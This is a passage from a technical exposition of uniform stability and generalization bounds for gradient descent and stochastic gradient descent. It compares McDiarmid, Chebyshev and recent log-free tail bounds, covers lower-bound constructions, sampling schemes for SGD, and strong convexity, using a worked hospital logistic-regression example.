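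To see this, take two indices i ≠ j and consider the average of g_i·g_j. Subtract from g_i its value after a fresh draw of z_j, and subtract from g_j its value after a fresh draw of z_i. Multiplying out gives g_i·g_j and three extra products, and each of the extra products averages to zero over z_i or z_j by the first condition. So the average of g_i·g_j equals the average of the product of the two differences. Each difference is at most 2γ, and therefore

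|E g_i g_j| ≤ 4γ²

There are fewer than n² such pairs, and each E g_i² is at most M², so the mean square of the sum is at most 4n²γ² + nM². Dividing by n and allowing for the 2γ that separates the sum from the gap, we get

root mean square of the gap ≤ 2γ + sqrt(4γ² + M²/n)

Feldman and Vondrák proved a bound of this order in 2018, and *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) states it with these constants.

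This is already enough to give the hospital a nontrivial guarantee. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity exceeds ten times its root mean square with probability at most 1%. With 10,000 records and ηT = 100, γ is 0.02 and the root mean square is at most 0.081, so the gap is at most 0.81 with 99% confidence, compared with 6.1 from McDiarmid's inequality. With ηT = √n, the bound is about 81/√n, which is below 1 when n exceeds about 6,600.

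Chebyshev's inequality also justifies longer training than McDiarmid's. Apart from the sampling error of the best model in the ball, the trained model's excess loss is at most the bound on the gap plus the remaining training loss, 2/(ηT). For 10,000 records and δ = 1%, this total reaches its minimum of 0.71 at ηT ≈ 6 with McDiarmid's inequality, compared with 0.31 at ηT ≈ 18 with Chebyshev's.

### Small failure probabilities

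Chebyshev's inequality gives a weak bound when δ is small, because the bound grows like 1/√δ. Feldman and Vondrák explain that small values of δ come up in practice because people train many times with different settings and keep the run with the best training loss. Suppose the hospital tries 1,000 settings and wants all 1,000 bounds to hold at once with 99% confidence. Each must then fail with probability at most 1 in 100,000. Lowering δ from 1% to that value multiplies Chebyshev's bound by 32 but McDiarmid's deviation term by only 1.6. Research since 2018 has tried to combine the small multiple of γ in the mean-square bound with logarithmic dependence on δ.

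The first improvement, by Feldman and Vondrák in 2018, replaced γ√n with √(γM). Their original proof used a technique from differential privacy, the study of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one person's data. Their 2019 paper gives a much simpler proof, which splits the sample into blocks of n′ examples. The gap is the average of the gaps on the blocks. If we fix everything outside a block, the gap on that block is a smaller version of the same problem, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds it by about γ√n′ + M/√n′. This is smallest at n′ = M/γ, where it equals 2√(γM). When γ is of order 1/√n, the bound goes to zero, but slowly, like n^(−1/4).

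Their 2019 result adds a second operation. Pick a test point z and ask how much the trained model's loss at z varies from one sample to another. By McDiarmid's inequality, it nearly always stays within about γ√n of its average φ(z). The function φ doesn't depend on the sample, so it contributes only ordinary sampling error, of order M/√n. The remainder has a range of about γ√n instead of M. Once the range is smaller, splitting the sample into blocks costs less. On the smaller blocks the remainder varies less still, so its range can shrink again, and so on. Each round adds an error of order γ, and it takes about log n rounds to finish. Up to a constant factor, the final bound is

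γ·ln n·ln(n/δ) + M·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n)

The difficult part is cutting off the rare values that fall outside the smaller range, because this shifts the function's mean, and subtracting the new mean can double the stability constant. Doubling it in every round would multiply the bound by a factor that grows faster than any power of log n. Feldman and Vondrák avoid this by letting the range shift with the sample so that the mean stays at zero and the stability constant stays at γ.

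Bousquet and colleagues removed one of the logarithms and greatly simplified the proof. They worked with moments, which are often easier to handle than probabilities. Let ‖X‖_p denote (E|X|^p)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e·‖X‖_p with probability at most e^(−p), so choosing p = ln(1/δ) turns a moment bound into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If ‖X‖_p grows like √p, X has a Gaussian-type tail, and if it grows like p, X has a heavier, exponential tail.

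Their proof groups the examples into nested blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averages g_i over more and more of the examples in its own block. When the block size goes from m to 2m, the proof averages g_i over m more examples, which changes it by about γ√(pm). If we fix the examples outside a block of m, the m changes in that block are independent and have mean zero, so their sum has size about √(pm) times γ√(pm), or pmγ. There are n/m blocks, and adding them up in the worst case gives pnγ. This total is the same at every block size, and there are about log₂ n block sizes, so dividing by n gives a stability term for the gap of order pγ·log n. Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the logarithm could also be removed, since the mean-square bound has none.

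Each improved bound on the gap increases the training length ηT that balances the remaining training loss against that bound. Under McDiarmid's inequality, this length is of order n^(1/4), and the guarantee on the excess loss shrinks like n^(−1/4). The 2018 tail bound allows a length of order n^(1/3), with a guarantee of order n^(−1/3). With a stability term linear in γ, gradient descent can run for ηT of order √n, up to logarithms, with a guarantee of order 1/√n, which is also the best possible rate on average.

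### How the last logarithm went

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen answered the question. For every uniformly stable algorithm with a loss between 0 and M, and every p ≥ 2,

‖R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))‖_p ≤ 33pγ + M·sqrt(2p/n)

Their proof first splits off the part of g_i that depends on z_i alone. Let ζ_i be the average of g_i over all the other examples, and let h_i = g_i − ζ_i. The ζ_i are independent, because each depends on a different example, and they have mean zero and lie between −M and M. McDiarmid's inequality is efficient for a sum of such variables. It bounds the p-th moment of the sum of the ζ_i by M·sqrt(2pn), which becomes the sampling term. The remainder is the sum of the h_i. Each h_i averages to zero over z_i with the other examples fixed, and also over the other examples with z_i fixed.

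Suppose for now that every example is a fair coin flip, so the sample is a vector ε of n signs. A function that averages to zero over ε_i must have the form h_i = ε_i·q_i, where q_i depends only on the other signs. Let F be the sum of the h_i, and let b be the most that flipping another sign can change h_i, which is 2γ in our problem. It is enough to show that the average of exp(t|F|) stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n, for t = c/(nb) with c about 0.13, because the p-th moment of F is then at most a constant times pnb.

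The exponential of tF is the product of the factors exp(t·h_i). For |x| ≤ 1/4,

exp(x) ≤ sqrt(1 + 2x)·exp(4x²)

so the product splits into a part that involves the sum of the h_i² and a part that involves the product of the terms 1 + 2t·h_i. The sum of squares gives no trouble. Its square root is at most nb/2 on average, and flipping one sign changes it by at most b√n. McDiarmid's inequality then keeps it at the scale nb, which is the scale we are aiming for.

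So the proof depends on the average of the product of the terms 1 + ε_i·a_i, where a_i = 2t·q_i. If the a_i were constants, the factors would be independent with mean 1 and the average would be exactly 1, but each a_i depends slightly on the other signs. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle this by counting the fixed points of a random map Φ on sign vectors. Let U_1, …, U_n be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The i-th entry of Φ(x) is +1 if U_i ≤ a_i(x) and −1 otherwise. The probability that Φ(x) = x is the product of the terms (1 + x_i·a_i(x))/2. Summing over all 2^n sign vectors shows that the expected number of fixed points equals the average above.

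With constant a_i, the map sends every x to the same vector, so there is exactly one fixed point. The proof shows that weak dependence can't create many more. Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from x in s places. For y to be fixed too, U_i must fall between a_i(x) and a_i(y) in each of those places. These two values are at most 2c(s − 1)/n apart, so the probability of this is at most (2c(s − 1)/((1 − c)n))^s. At most (en/s)^s vectors y differ from x in s places. When these two bounds are multiplied, the powers of n cancel, and the sum over all s is less than 2 for every n. The expected number of fixed points therefore stays below a constant. This argument treats all n coordinates at once, whereas the earlier proofs added up errors over log n block sizes.

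The last step extends the coin-flip result to real training examples. We draw a second, independent sample, pair each z_i with its counterpart z_i′, and use a coin flip ε_i to choose which of the two goes into the training sample. The training sample has the same distribution as before. Once we fix the n pairs, only the signs are random, so the coin-flip result applies. Fixing the pairs means that one of the two averages that have to be zero may no longer be zero, and correcting for this adds a term of order pnb. In total, the p-th moment of the sum of the h_i is at most 16pnb. Substituting b = 2γ and dividing by n gives 32pγ. Adding the 2γ that separates the sum from the gap, which is at most pγ, gives a bound of 33pγ.

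### What the constants are worth

For a failure probability of 1%, we take p = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The stability term in the August bound is then e·33·4.6·γ, or about 413γ. McDiarmid's stability term is about 3.03·√n·γ, so the August term is smaller only when n exceeds about 18,500. The table shows the whole bound for G = M = 1, δ = 1% and ηT = √n.

| Bound on the gap | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
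|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, from McDiarmid's inequality | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, with the factor log n | 119 | 17 | 2.3 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Mean-square bound with Chebyshev's inequality | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.0081 |

The August bound falls below 1 only near n = 700,000. With the factor log n, that takes about 650 million examples.

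*Algorithmic Stability I*, the November sequel, proves a slightly better bound, 31pγ + 4M·sqrt(p/n), by a different method. Its stability term is smaller than McDiarmid's from about n = 16,350, and the whole bound falls below 1 near n = 640,000. Some of the remaining looseness comes from rounding, because the theorem uses the factor 15p in place of a more complicated expression from its proof. At p = 4.6, the factor is 69 and the expression is 43. Using the expression directly would lower the two thresholds to about 6,200 and 250,000.

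At δ = 1%, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound about ten times tighter than any of them. With ηT = √n, the November bound is tighter only when δ is below about 1 in 50,000. For the hospital's 1,000 settings, the November bound is about 2,000/√n and Chebyshev's is about 2,600/√n. At δ = 1 in ten billion, they are about 3,900/√n and 810,000/√n. The logarithmic dependence on δ therefore matters a great deal for very small failure probabilities, but a hospital that trains one model should use the mean-square bound.

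Even Chebyshev's bound may be far from tight. For the coin-flip loss, the gap stays below about 3.3γ in 99% of samples, while the stability part of the bound is about 40γ.

### Unequal sensitivities and unbounded losses

Uniform stability uses the same γ for every position in the sample, which makes the bound looser than necessary when a few examples have much more influence than the rest. Suppose the hospital gives 100 of its 10,000 records ten times the weight of the others, so that replacing one of them changes the loss ten times as much. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen allow a separate constant γ_j for each position and replace γ with the root mean square of the γ_j. In this example the root mean square is 1.4 times the constant for an ordinary record, whereas uniform stability has to use the largest γ_j, which is 10 times that constant. McDiarmid's inequality also sums squares, so it has the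 same advantage, but its bound still has the extra factor of √n.

The sequel also sharpens the sampling term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

84·γ_rms·ln(e²/δ) + 2·sqrt(V·ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4M·ln(e²/δ)/n

where γ_rms is the root mean square of the γ_j and V is the variance of the trained model's loss on a fresh example. For a loss between 0 and M, V is at most R(M − R), where R is the model's population risk. A model that is nearly always right therefore has a small sampling error. If both γ and R are of order 1/n, the whole bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

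All of these results assume that the loss is bounded. The squared error of a regression with unbounded noise has no finite bound M, and a single extreme record can move the model a long way. Kontorovich extended McDiarmid's inequality to some functions with unbounded differences in 2014, and Bousquet and colleagues suggested combining such extensions with their theorem. In June 2026, Lei, Bonnerjee, Han and Wu took a related approach, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen summarise. This approach allows the limit on the effect of replacing an example to be random, provided it has a finite p-th moment. The failure probability is then the sum of an exponentially small term and a term that falls only as a power of the deviation. With heavy-tailed data some such term is unavoidable, since one extreme example can produce a large gap by itself.

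### Why γ and M alone can't give more

Liu and Lu (2020) showed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that a better proof could not replace γ in the stability term with something of smaller order. They construct a stable algorithm whose gap is at least γ/4 + M/(32√n) with probability at least 3/64. This result doesn't settle whether a better proof could remove the factor ln(1/δ) from that term.

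The examples in their construction are vectors along 4n² perpendicular directions, with a positive and a negative copy in each direction. The correct answer for each vector is the vector itself. With so many directions, a sample of n examples usually contains no direction twice. For any direction in the sample, the algorithm predicts a short vector that points towards the copy in the sample. This lowers the loss on every training example by an amount proportional to γ and raises the loss on the opposite copy by the same amount, so the population risk doesn't change. The sampling term comes from making half of the vectors twice as long as the others. With constant probability, the sample contains about √n/2 more short vectors than long ones, so its average loss is lower than the population's.

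This result does not cover small δ. Bousquet and colleagues gave a lower bound for the sum of the g_i that includes the factor p. In their example, each z_i is a random sign, S is the sum of the signs, and the g_i add up to MS + γ(S² − n). For p up to n, the p-th moment of this sum is at least a constant times pnγ + M√(pn). But an individual g_i can be as large as M + γ(n − 1), and no g_i can exceed M when the loss lies between 0 and M, so no learning algorithm with such a loss could produce these functions.

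The coin-flip loss has the same problem. With probability around e^(−p), the sample has an imbalance z̄ of order √(p/n), which drives the weight to order γ√(np). The gap is the product of the two, so it is of order γp, as a lower bound would need. But the loss also scales with the weight. If we keep the loss within a range of M by projecting the weight onto an interval, the gap can't exceed (M/2)·|z̄|, which is ordinary sampling error. The projection takes effect just when γp would start to exceed M√(p/n).

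*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, August 2026) gets around this with a new construction. The gap in the coin-flip example is a large weight times a small imbalance, whereas the gap in the new construction is a small weight, of order γp, times a large imbalance. Each example now carries a number of independent random signs, or features, that is exponential in n. For any one feature, it is extremely unlikely that five eighths of the examples have the value +1, but with so many features, the probability that one of them is this lopsided can be as large as about e^(−p/2).

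The algorithm scores each feature by the number of +1s minus the number of −1s in the sample. A feature's weight is zero until its score comes close to the lopsided level, then rises by γ/2 for each additional point, up to a cap of order γp. Replacing one example changes any score by at most 2, so it changes any weight by at most γ, however many features there are. The predicted loss depends on the largest weights rather than on their sum, so it is stable too. When one feature becomes lopsided, the model's loss is lower on the examples where that feature is +1. Those make up at least five eighths of the training sample but only half of the population, so the training loss is below the population loss by an amount of order γp. The weight is small enough that the loss always stays within its range.

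Dewasurendra includes features with caps at several scales, each four times the last, so that a single algorithm works for every confidence level at once. For all p from 1 up to a constant times n, the gap is at least a constant times

min{M, γp + M·sqrt(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p). The November sequel gives a version of this result for every sample size and every p ≥ 1, with the constant 1/256. Together with the upper bounds, this settles how the worst-case gap depends on γ, M, n and δ, up to constant factors. Those factors are still a long way apart. The stability term has a coefficient of 84 in the upper bound (e times 31) and 1/256 in the lower one.

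As Dewasurendra points out, these results limit the usual two-step analysis of an optimiser, which first finds γ and then applies a general theorem that uses only γ and M. Such a theorem must contain a term of order γ·ln(1/δ). A sharper guarantee for a particular optimiser must also use other information, such as the curvature of the loss, the randomness of training, the distribution of the data or the number of features. The algorithm in the lower bound is artificial, and gradient descent on a smooth convex loss may well have a thinner tail. It does in the projected coin-flip problem, which has only one weight, confined to an interval, so its gap never exceeds ordinary sampling error, however long training lasts.

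## Stochastic gradient descent: the changed example is visited at random times

A full-batch step on a million records computes a million gradients and then moves the weights once. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights after every gradient:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z_{i_t})

Step t uses the example with index i_t. Some programs sample with replacement, drawing each index at random from all n examples. Others use random reshuffling, which goes through the sample in a random order and shuffles it again for each pass. In both, the replaced example affects only about one step in n, but in that step it has the full weight instead of the 1/n it has in full-batch gradient descent. These two differences cancel when we average over the seed, but they may not in a single run, which complicates the use of McDiarmid's inequality.

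We keep the assumptions of the full-batch case, and no step size exceeds 2/β.

### Stability on average over the seed

Take two samples that differ only at position i, and train on both with the same seed, so that the two runs use the same positions in the same order. With probability 1 − 1/n, step t uses a shared example. Both runs then apply the same non-expansive update, and the distance between them does not grow. With probability 1/n, the step uses the replaced example. Each run then moves by at most η_t G, so the distance grows by at most 2η_t G. On average over the seed,

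E D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/n)·E D_t + (1/n)·(E D_t + 2η_t G) = E D_t + 2η_t G/n

Adding up the steps and multiplying by G gives the theorem that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016:

γ ≤ (2G²/n)·Σ η_t

This is the same value as for full-batch descent with the same total step length. It also holds for random reshuffling. In any run, D_T is at most 2G times the sum of the step sizes at the steps that use position i, and under either sampling scheme each step has a 1/n chance of using it.

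The shared seed is only a device for the proof. The definition of γ compares the average loss of runs on S with the average loss of runs on S′, so γ doesn't depend on how we pair the runs. Shin and Park point out that lower bounds must therefore hold for every pairing.

### Why it mattered for several passes

Earlier guarantees for SGD covered a single pass over the data. Each example is new to the model when SGD first visits it, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk, and SGD minimises the population risk directly. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on the examples and this argument no longer holds, yet people routinely train for many passes.

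The stability bound doesn't need fresh examples. Hardt and colleagues combine it with a bound on how far the training loss still is from its minimum. Suppose the step size is constant and the output is the average of the weights before each step. By a standard result, its expected training loss exceeds the minimum by at most r²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, where r is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. Averaging the weights also halves the stability bound, because the runs are closer together early on. In total, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by at most

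G²ηT/n + r²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

For k passes, T = kn, and the best step size makes this (rG/√n)·√(2 + 1/k). In the hospital's logistic regression, with r = G = 1 and 10,000 records, that is 0.0173 after one pass, 0.0145 after ten, and never less than 0.0141. The classical single-pass argument gives 0.01, so the stability argument doesn't improve the worst case, but it does show that further passes are safe as long as the steps get shorter. It also compares the model with the minimum training loss, which Hardt and colleagues note can be considerably lower than the best achievable population risk.

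*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound proportional to T/n for convex losses and constant steps, so the upper bound on stability has the right order. With the linear losses from the full-batch case, each visit to position i moves the two runs 2ηG further apart, and no later step brings them closer. Position i is visited T/n times on average, so the average loss differs by exactly 2G²ηT/n.

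### Averaging the loss over the seed

McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much replacing one example can change the result, but this γ limits only the average change over seeds. With an unlucky seed, SGD may visit the replaced example many times. The simplest remedy is to average the loss over seeds first. Let ℓ̄(S, z) be the mean loss on z over all runs of SGD on the sample S. It depends only on S and z, lies between 0 and M, and changes by at most γ when we replace one example, so every bound for deterministic algorithms applies to it.

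If SGD makes one pass over the hospital's 10,000 records with η = 0.0001, then ηT = 1 and γ = 0.0002. By the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound, the generalisation gap averaged over all seeds is then at most 0.076 with probability 99% over the sample. This is the same bound as for full-batch descent.

That guarantee may be useless for the single run that the hospital does. For example, an algorithm could flip a coin and return a model whose loss on every training example is 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and whose loss everywhere else is 1/2 in both cases. Averaged over the coin flip, the loss is 1/2 at every point whatever the sample, so γ = 0. But if the data never repeat, the gap is +1/2 or −1/2 in every run.

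Two facts make this less of a problem for SGD. First, a model's population risk can't be lower than the best achievable, so its excess over that best value is never negative. If the excess averages 0.02 across seeds, then by Markov's inequality at most one seed in ten gives an excess above 0.2. Second, when the loss is convex in the weights, averaging the weights of many runs gives a model whose population risk is at most the average of the runs' risks.

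### Fixing the seed and counting visits

Once we fix the seed, SGD is a deterministic algorithm. Suppose it visits position i exactly N_i times. With a constant step, replacing the example there moves the final weights by at most 2ηG·N_i and the loss at any point by at most

γ_i = 2ηG²·N_i

The visit counts N_i add up to T for every seed, so the average of the γ_i is 2ηG²T/n. This average bounds the expected gap for each seed separately. The gap has bounded differences c_i = 2γ_i + M/n = 4ηG²N_i + M/n.

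With random reshuffling, every N_i equals k after k full passes, so each seed has the stability constant 2G²ηT/n, with no averaging. The bound 0.076 therefore applies to the hospital's actual single-pass run.

Sampling with replacement spreads the visits unevenly. In 10,000 draws from 10,000 records, SGD misses about 3,680 records, visits as many once, and visits about 1,840 twice and 610 three times. The most visited record usually comes up six or seven times. McDiarmid's inequality needs only the sum of the c_i², which is

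16η²G⁴·Σ N_i² + 8ηG²M·T/n + M²/n

Σ N_i² equals T plus twice the number of pairs of steps that use the same example. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of steps, and each matches with probability 1/n, so the sum averages T + T(T − 1)/n. In the hospital's case the average is 19,999, about double the 10,000 under reshuffling. The sum varies little between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 141, and after training the hospital can compute it exactly by counting how often each example was used. The bound on the gap comes to 0.097.

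Uniform stability uses the largest N_i for every position, which is seven visits here and gives a bound of 0.44. McDiarmid's inequality with unequal constants gives a bound less than a quarter as large, because a few heavily visited records contribute little to a sum of 10,000 squares.

Sampling with replacement makes the stability part of the deviation about √(1 + n/T) times as large as reshuffling does. The factor is 1.41 for one pass and 1.05 for ten. For one pass at 99% confidence, the bound stays below 1 up to ηT ≈ 11.5, compared with 16 for reshuffling.

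For any seed chosen without looking at the data, these bounds hold with probability 1 − δ over the sample, and therefore also over the sample and the seed together. A hospital that trains with 1,000 seeds and keeps the run it likes best must still divide δ by 1,000.

### Treating the draws as further inputs

Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, apply McDiarmid's inequality to the algorithm's random draws as well as to the training examples. They wanted guarantees for methods such as bagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. When SGD samples with replacement, its indices i_1, …, i_T are independent, so they can also be inputs to the inequality.

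Putting all n + T inputs into a single application of the inequality fails. The c_i of an example would have to cover every possible sequence of draws, including the one that picks the same example T times. Elisseeff and colleagues therefore work in two stages. They fix the sample and let only the draws vary. Let ρ be the largest change in loss that changing one draw can cause. The gap changes by at most 2ρ, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps it near its average over the draws. This average depends on the sample alone, and a second application, with the seed-averaged γ, controls it. If each stage fails with probability at most δ/2, the bound on the gap, in terms of replacement, is

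γ + (2nγ + M)·sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + ρ·sqrt(2T·ln(2/δ))

In SGD, changing one draw makes the two runs differ in one step, after which they use the same examples, so ρ = 2ηG². For the hospital's single pass, ρ is 0.0002 and the three terms are 0.0002, 0.081 and 0.065, which add up to 0.147.

That is worse than the 0.097 we got by counting visits. Compared with full-batch descent, the two-stage method multiplies the stability part of the deviation by about 1 + √(n/T), while counting visits multiplies it by √(1 + n/T). The two-stage factor is larger because the method adds the deviation from the draws to the deviation from the sample, whereas with a fixed seed the corresponding contributions add as squares. But the two-stage method needs only the average stability and ρ, so it also works when we have no formula for the sensitivity under each seed. It doesn't directly cover random reshuffling,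 where the draws are dependent.

### Sharper bounds, and what is random in each

The bounds from all three methods contain the extra factor √n from McDiarmid's inequality, so they become vacuous at the training lengths that give the best average performance. Feldman and Vondrák obtained the first nearly optimal high-probability bounds for SGD with several passes in 2019. Later work has mostly dealt with uneven visits to examples and the random seed.

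Fan and Lei (2024), in *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, give each training example its own stability constant and apply the resulting bounds to SGD. With a fixed seed, these constants are the γ_i above. Their bound, as Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen state it, depends on the root mean square of the constants, γ_rms, and is of order

γ_rms·ln n·ln(1/δ) + M·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n)

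The uniform constant and the root mean square differ most when the steps shrink during training. In one reshuffled pass over 10,000 records with η_t = c/√t, replacing the record that SGD visits at step t changes the loss by at most 2G²c/√t. For the first record visited, this bound is 2G²c at any sample size, so a uniform constant would not shrink as the sample grows. The root mean square of the bounds over all 10,000 records is 32 times smaller.

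The log-free bound of November 2026 and the mean-square bound also use γ_rms. We can therefore use Chebyshev's inequality at ηT = 100, where McDiarmid's inequality gave no useful bound. With 99% confidence, a reshuffled run has a gap of at most 0.81, the same bound as for full-batch descent. When sampling with replacement, the bound is 0.85 for ten passes with η = 0.001, but 1.14, which is vacuous, for one pass with η = 0.01. The total step length is the same in both cases, but ten passes spread it more evenly over the records.

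Another approach averages over seeds without letting positive and negative gaps cancel. Yuan and Li (2023), in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, define a mean-square stability constant γ_2. For every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′ and every test point z, the squared difference in loss between two runs with the same seed must average at most γ_2² over seeds. The coin-flipping algorithm above can't have a small γ_2, because its loss on a training example changes by 1/2 when that example leaves the sample.

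For SGD with replacement, on a convex smooth loss, Yuan and Li show that

γ_2 = 2G²·sqrt(10·[Σ η_t²/n + (Σ η_t)²/n²])

is enough. Counting visits gives the same expression without the factor 10. The squared difference in loss is at most 4G⁴ times the square of the sum of the step sizes at the visits to position i, and this sum has mean Σ η_t/n and variance at most Σ η_t²/n. For one pass with constant steps, γ_2 is therefore about √2 times the seed-averaged γ.

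Yuan and Li use γ_2 to bound the average over seeds of the gap's absolute value. With probability 1 − δ over the sample, this average is at most of order γ_2·ln n·ln(1/δ) + M·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n). By Markov's inequality, the gap then exceeds ten times this bound for at most one seed in ten.

A selection step based on bagging gives a guarantee that is nearly as strong over the seeds as over the sample. For example, the hospital sets aside 100 of its 10,000 records and trains on the rest with K different seeds, where K is at least 2·ln(2/δ), or 11 runs for δ = 1%. It keeps the run whose loss on the records set aside is closest to its training loss. The gap of that run is small with probability 1 − δ over the sample and all K seeds. This requires K training runs and, with only 1% of the records set aside, makes the sampling term about ten times as large.

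The November 2026 paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen avoids both the bagging and the factor ln n. Their concentration theorem holds for vectors as well as numbers, and they treat the loss at a test point as a vector with an entry for every possible seed. The length of this vector is the root mean square of its entries over the seeds, so mean-square stability is ordinary uniform stability for such vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the root mean square of the gap over the seeds therefore satisfies their variance bound for deterministic algorithms, with γ_2 in place of γ_rms and the variance V averaged over the seeds. This does not bound the gap for every seed, but by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1% of seeds have a gap more than ten times the root mean square.

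The table compares the guarantees for one pass over the hospital's records with ηT = 1 and δ = 1%. For Yuan and Li's two bounds, only the order is known, because their theorems leave the constants unspecified.

| Method | Quantity it bounds | What the 99% refers to | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over the seed, McDiarmid | Average gap over seeds | Sample | 0.076 |
| Fixed seed, reshuffling, McDiarmid | Gap of the run | Sample, for each seed | 0.076 |
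| Fixed seed, with replacement, McDiarmid | Gap of the run | Sample, for each seed | 0.097 |
| Elisseeff and colleagues | Gap of the run | Sample and draws together | 0.147 |
| Yuan and Li, no bagging | Average absolute gap over seeds | Sample | Order only |
| Yuan and Li, with bagging | Gap of the selected run | Sample and all K seeds | Order only |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | Root mean square gap over seeds | Sample | 0.185 |

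The last bound has no factor √n in its stability term, so it overtakes the others on larger samples.

For convex smooth losses, fixing the seed is usually better. It covers the run the hospital actually does, it needs no bagging, and the log-free bound also applies. Mean-square stability is a weaker requirement, because the sample on which training is most sensitive may differ from seed to seed. This makes it more useful for algorithms whose sensitivity we can't bound separately for each seed.

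### Replacing the gradient bound with the training loss

Every bound so far contains G, the length of the longest gradient that any example could produce. For least-squares regression with unrestricted weights, G is infinite. But an example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so a step on that example changes the weights little. Lei and Ying (2020) use this fact in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

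They replace uniform stability with on-average model stability. Let S^(i) be the sample with z_i replaced by a fresh random example. The constant ε satisfies

E[(1/n)·Σ ‖A(S) − A(S^(i))‖²] ≤ ε²

where the expectation covers the sample, the replacements and the seed. The worst case has disappeared from the definition, and we can use the typical size of the gradients.

A nonnegative β-smooth loss has a short gradient wherever its value is small. A gradient step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2β), and the loss can't fall below zero, so ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2βℓ. Now recall that the expected gap is the average difference in loss, at the swapped example, between the model that did not train on it and the model that did. By smoothness, that difference is at most the length of the second model's gradient times the distance between the models, plus β/2 times the squared distance. The average squared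 gradient is at most 2β times the expected training loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] ≤ ε·sqrt(2β·E R_S(A(S))) + βε²/2

This step doesn't use convexity. If the training loss is close to zero, the gap is of order ε² instead of ε.

Convexity comes in when we bound ε for SGD. Visits to shared examples still don't separate the runs. A visit to the replaced example adds a vector to the difference between the runs, and the squared length of this vector is at most 4βη² times the sum of the two runs' losses on their own version of that example. Averaged over positions and seeds, these losses are the training loss at that moment. Adding up the steps gives, with constant η,

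ε² ≤ 8eβ·(1 + T/n)·(η²/n)·Σ E R_S(w_t)

where e ≈ 2.718. The training losses along the path have taken the place of G², so fast optimisation improves the stability bound.

Suppose y = ⟨w*, x⟩ for some w* of length 1, every x has length at most 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Then β = 1. SGD starts at 0, takes n steps with η = 1/2 on examples drawn with replacement, and returns the average of its weights. Because w* fits every example perfectly, the training losses along the path add up to at most 2 in expectation, however large n is. So ε² is at most 8e/n and the expected gap is at most about 20/n, or 0.002 for 10,000 examples. No gradient along this path is longer than 1, but even with G = 1 the earlier bound G²ηT/n equals 1/2 at every sample size, which is as large as the loss can be at the start.

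Lei and Ying prove rates of order 1/n for such low-noise problems in general. They also show that the loss on each example needn't be convex, as long as the average loss over the sample is. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, find that whether more training widens the gap depends on the problem. They treat separately the case in which one model minimises the loss on every example.

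On-average model stability gives guarantees in expectation only, because it doesn't limit the worst-case effect of one example, which McDiarmid's inequality requires.

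## Strongly convex losses and weight decay: the effect of one example fades

On a convex loss, two full-batch runs whose training sets differ in one example can move apart by up to 2ηG/n at every step. Convexity alone does not guarantee that later steps shrink this gap, so the stability bound grows with the total step length. If the loss on each example is μ-strongly convex, each step also shrinks the gap left by earlier steps, so their effect fades.

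### Contraction at every step

We can write a μ-strongly convex loss as a convex loss ℓ_0 plus (μ/2)‖w‖². A gradient step on it is then

w − η∇ℓ(w, z) = (1 − ημ)·[w − (η/(1 − ημ))·∇ℓ_0(w, z)]

The bracket is a gradient step on a convex loss with smoothness β − μ. It is non-expansive if its step size is at most 2/(β − μ), which works out as η ≤ 2/(β + μ). The factor in front then shrinks all distances by 1 − ημ. For full-batch descent the growth recursion becomes

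D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ)·D_t + 2ηG/n

The pushes form a geometric series:

D_T ≤ (2G/(μn))·[1 − (1 − ημ)^T] ≤ 2G/(μn)

and therefore

γ ≤ 2G²/(μn)

however long training runs. At a distance of 2G/(μn), the contraction removes in each step exactly as much as the replaced example can add. The bound is the one for convex losses with 1/μ in place of the total step length ηT. With η = 1 and μ = 0.1, for example, a push loses a tenth of its size at each step, and less than 1% of it remains after 44 steps.

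The argument requires a gradient step to shrink the distance between any two points. If the loss is strongly convex only within separate regions, two runs can converge to different minima, and the argument fails.

### Why the weights must stay in a bounded region

No strongly convex loss is G-Lipschitz on the whole space, because at distance r from its minimum the gradient has norm at least μr. In *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, Li and Daescu (2026) take 2G²/(μn) as the baseline for momentum methods and assume both strong convexity and a bounded gradient for all weights. These two assumptions are compatible only if the weights stay in a bounded region.

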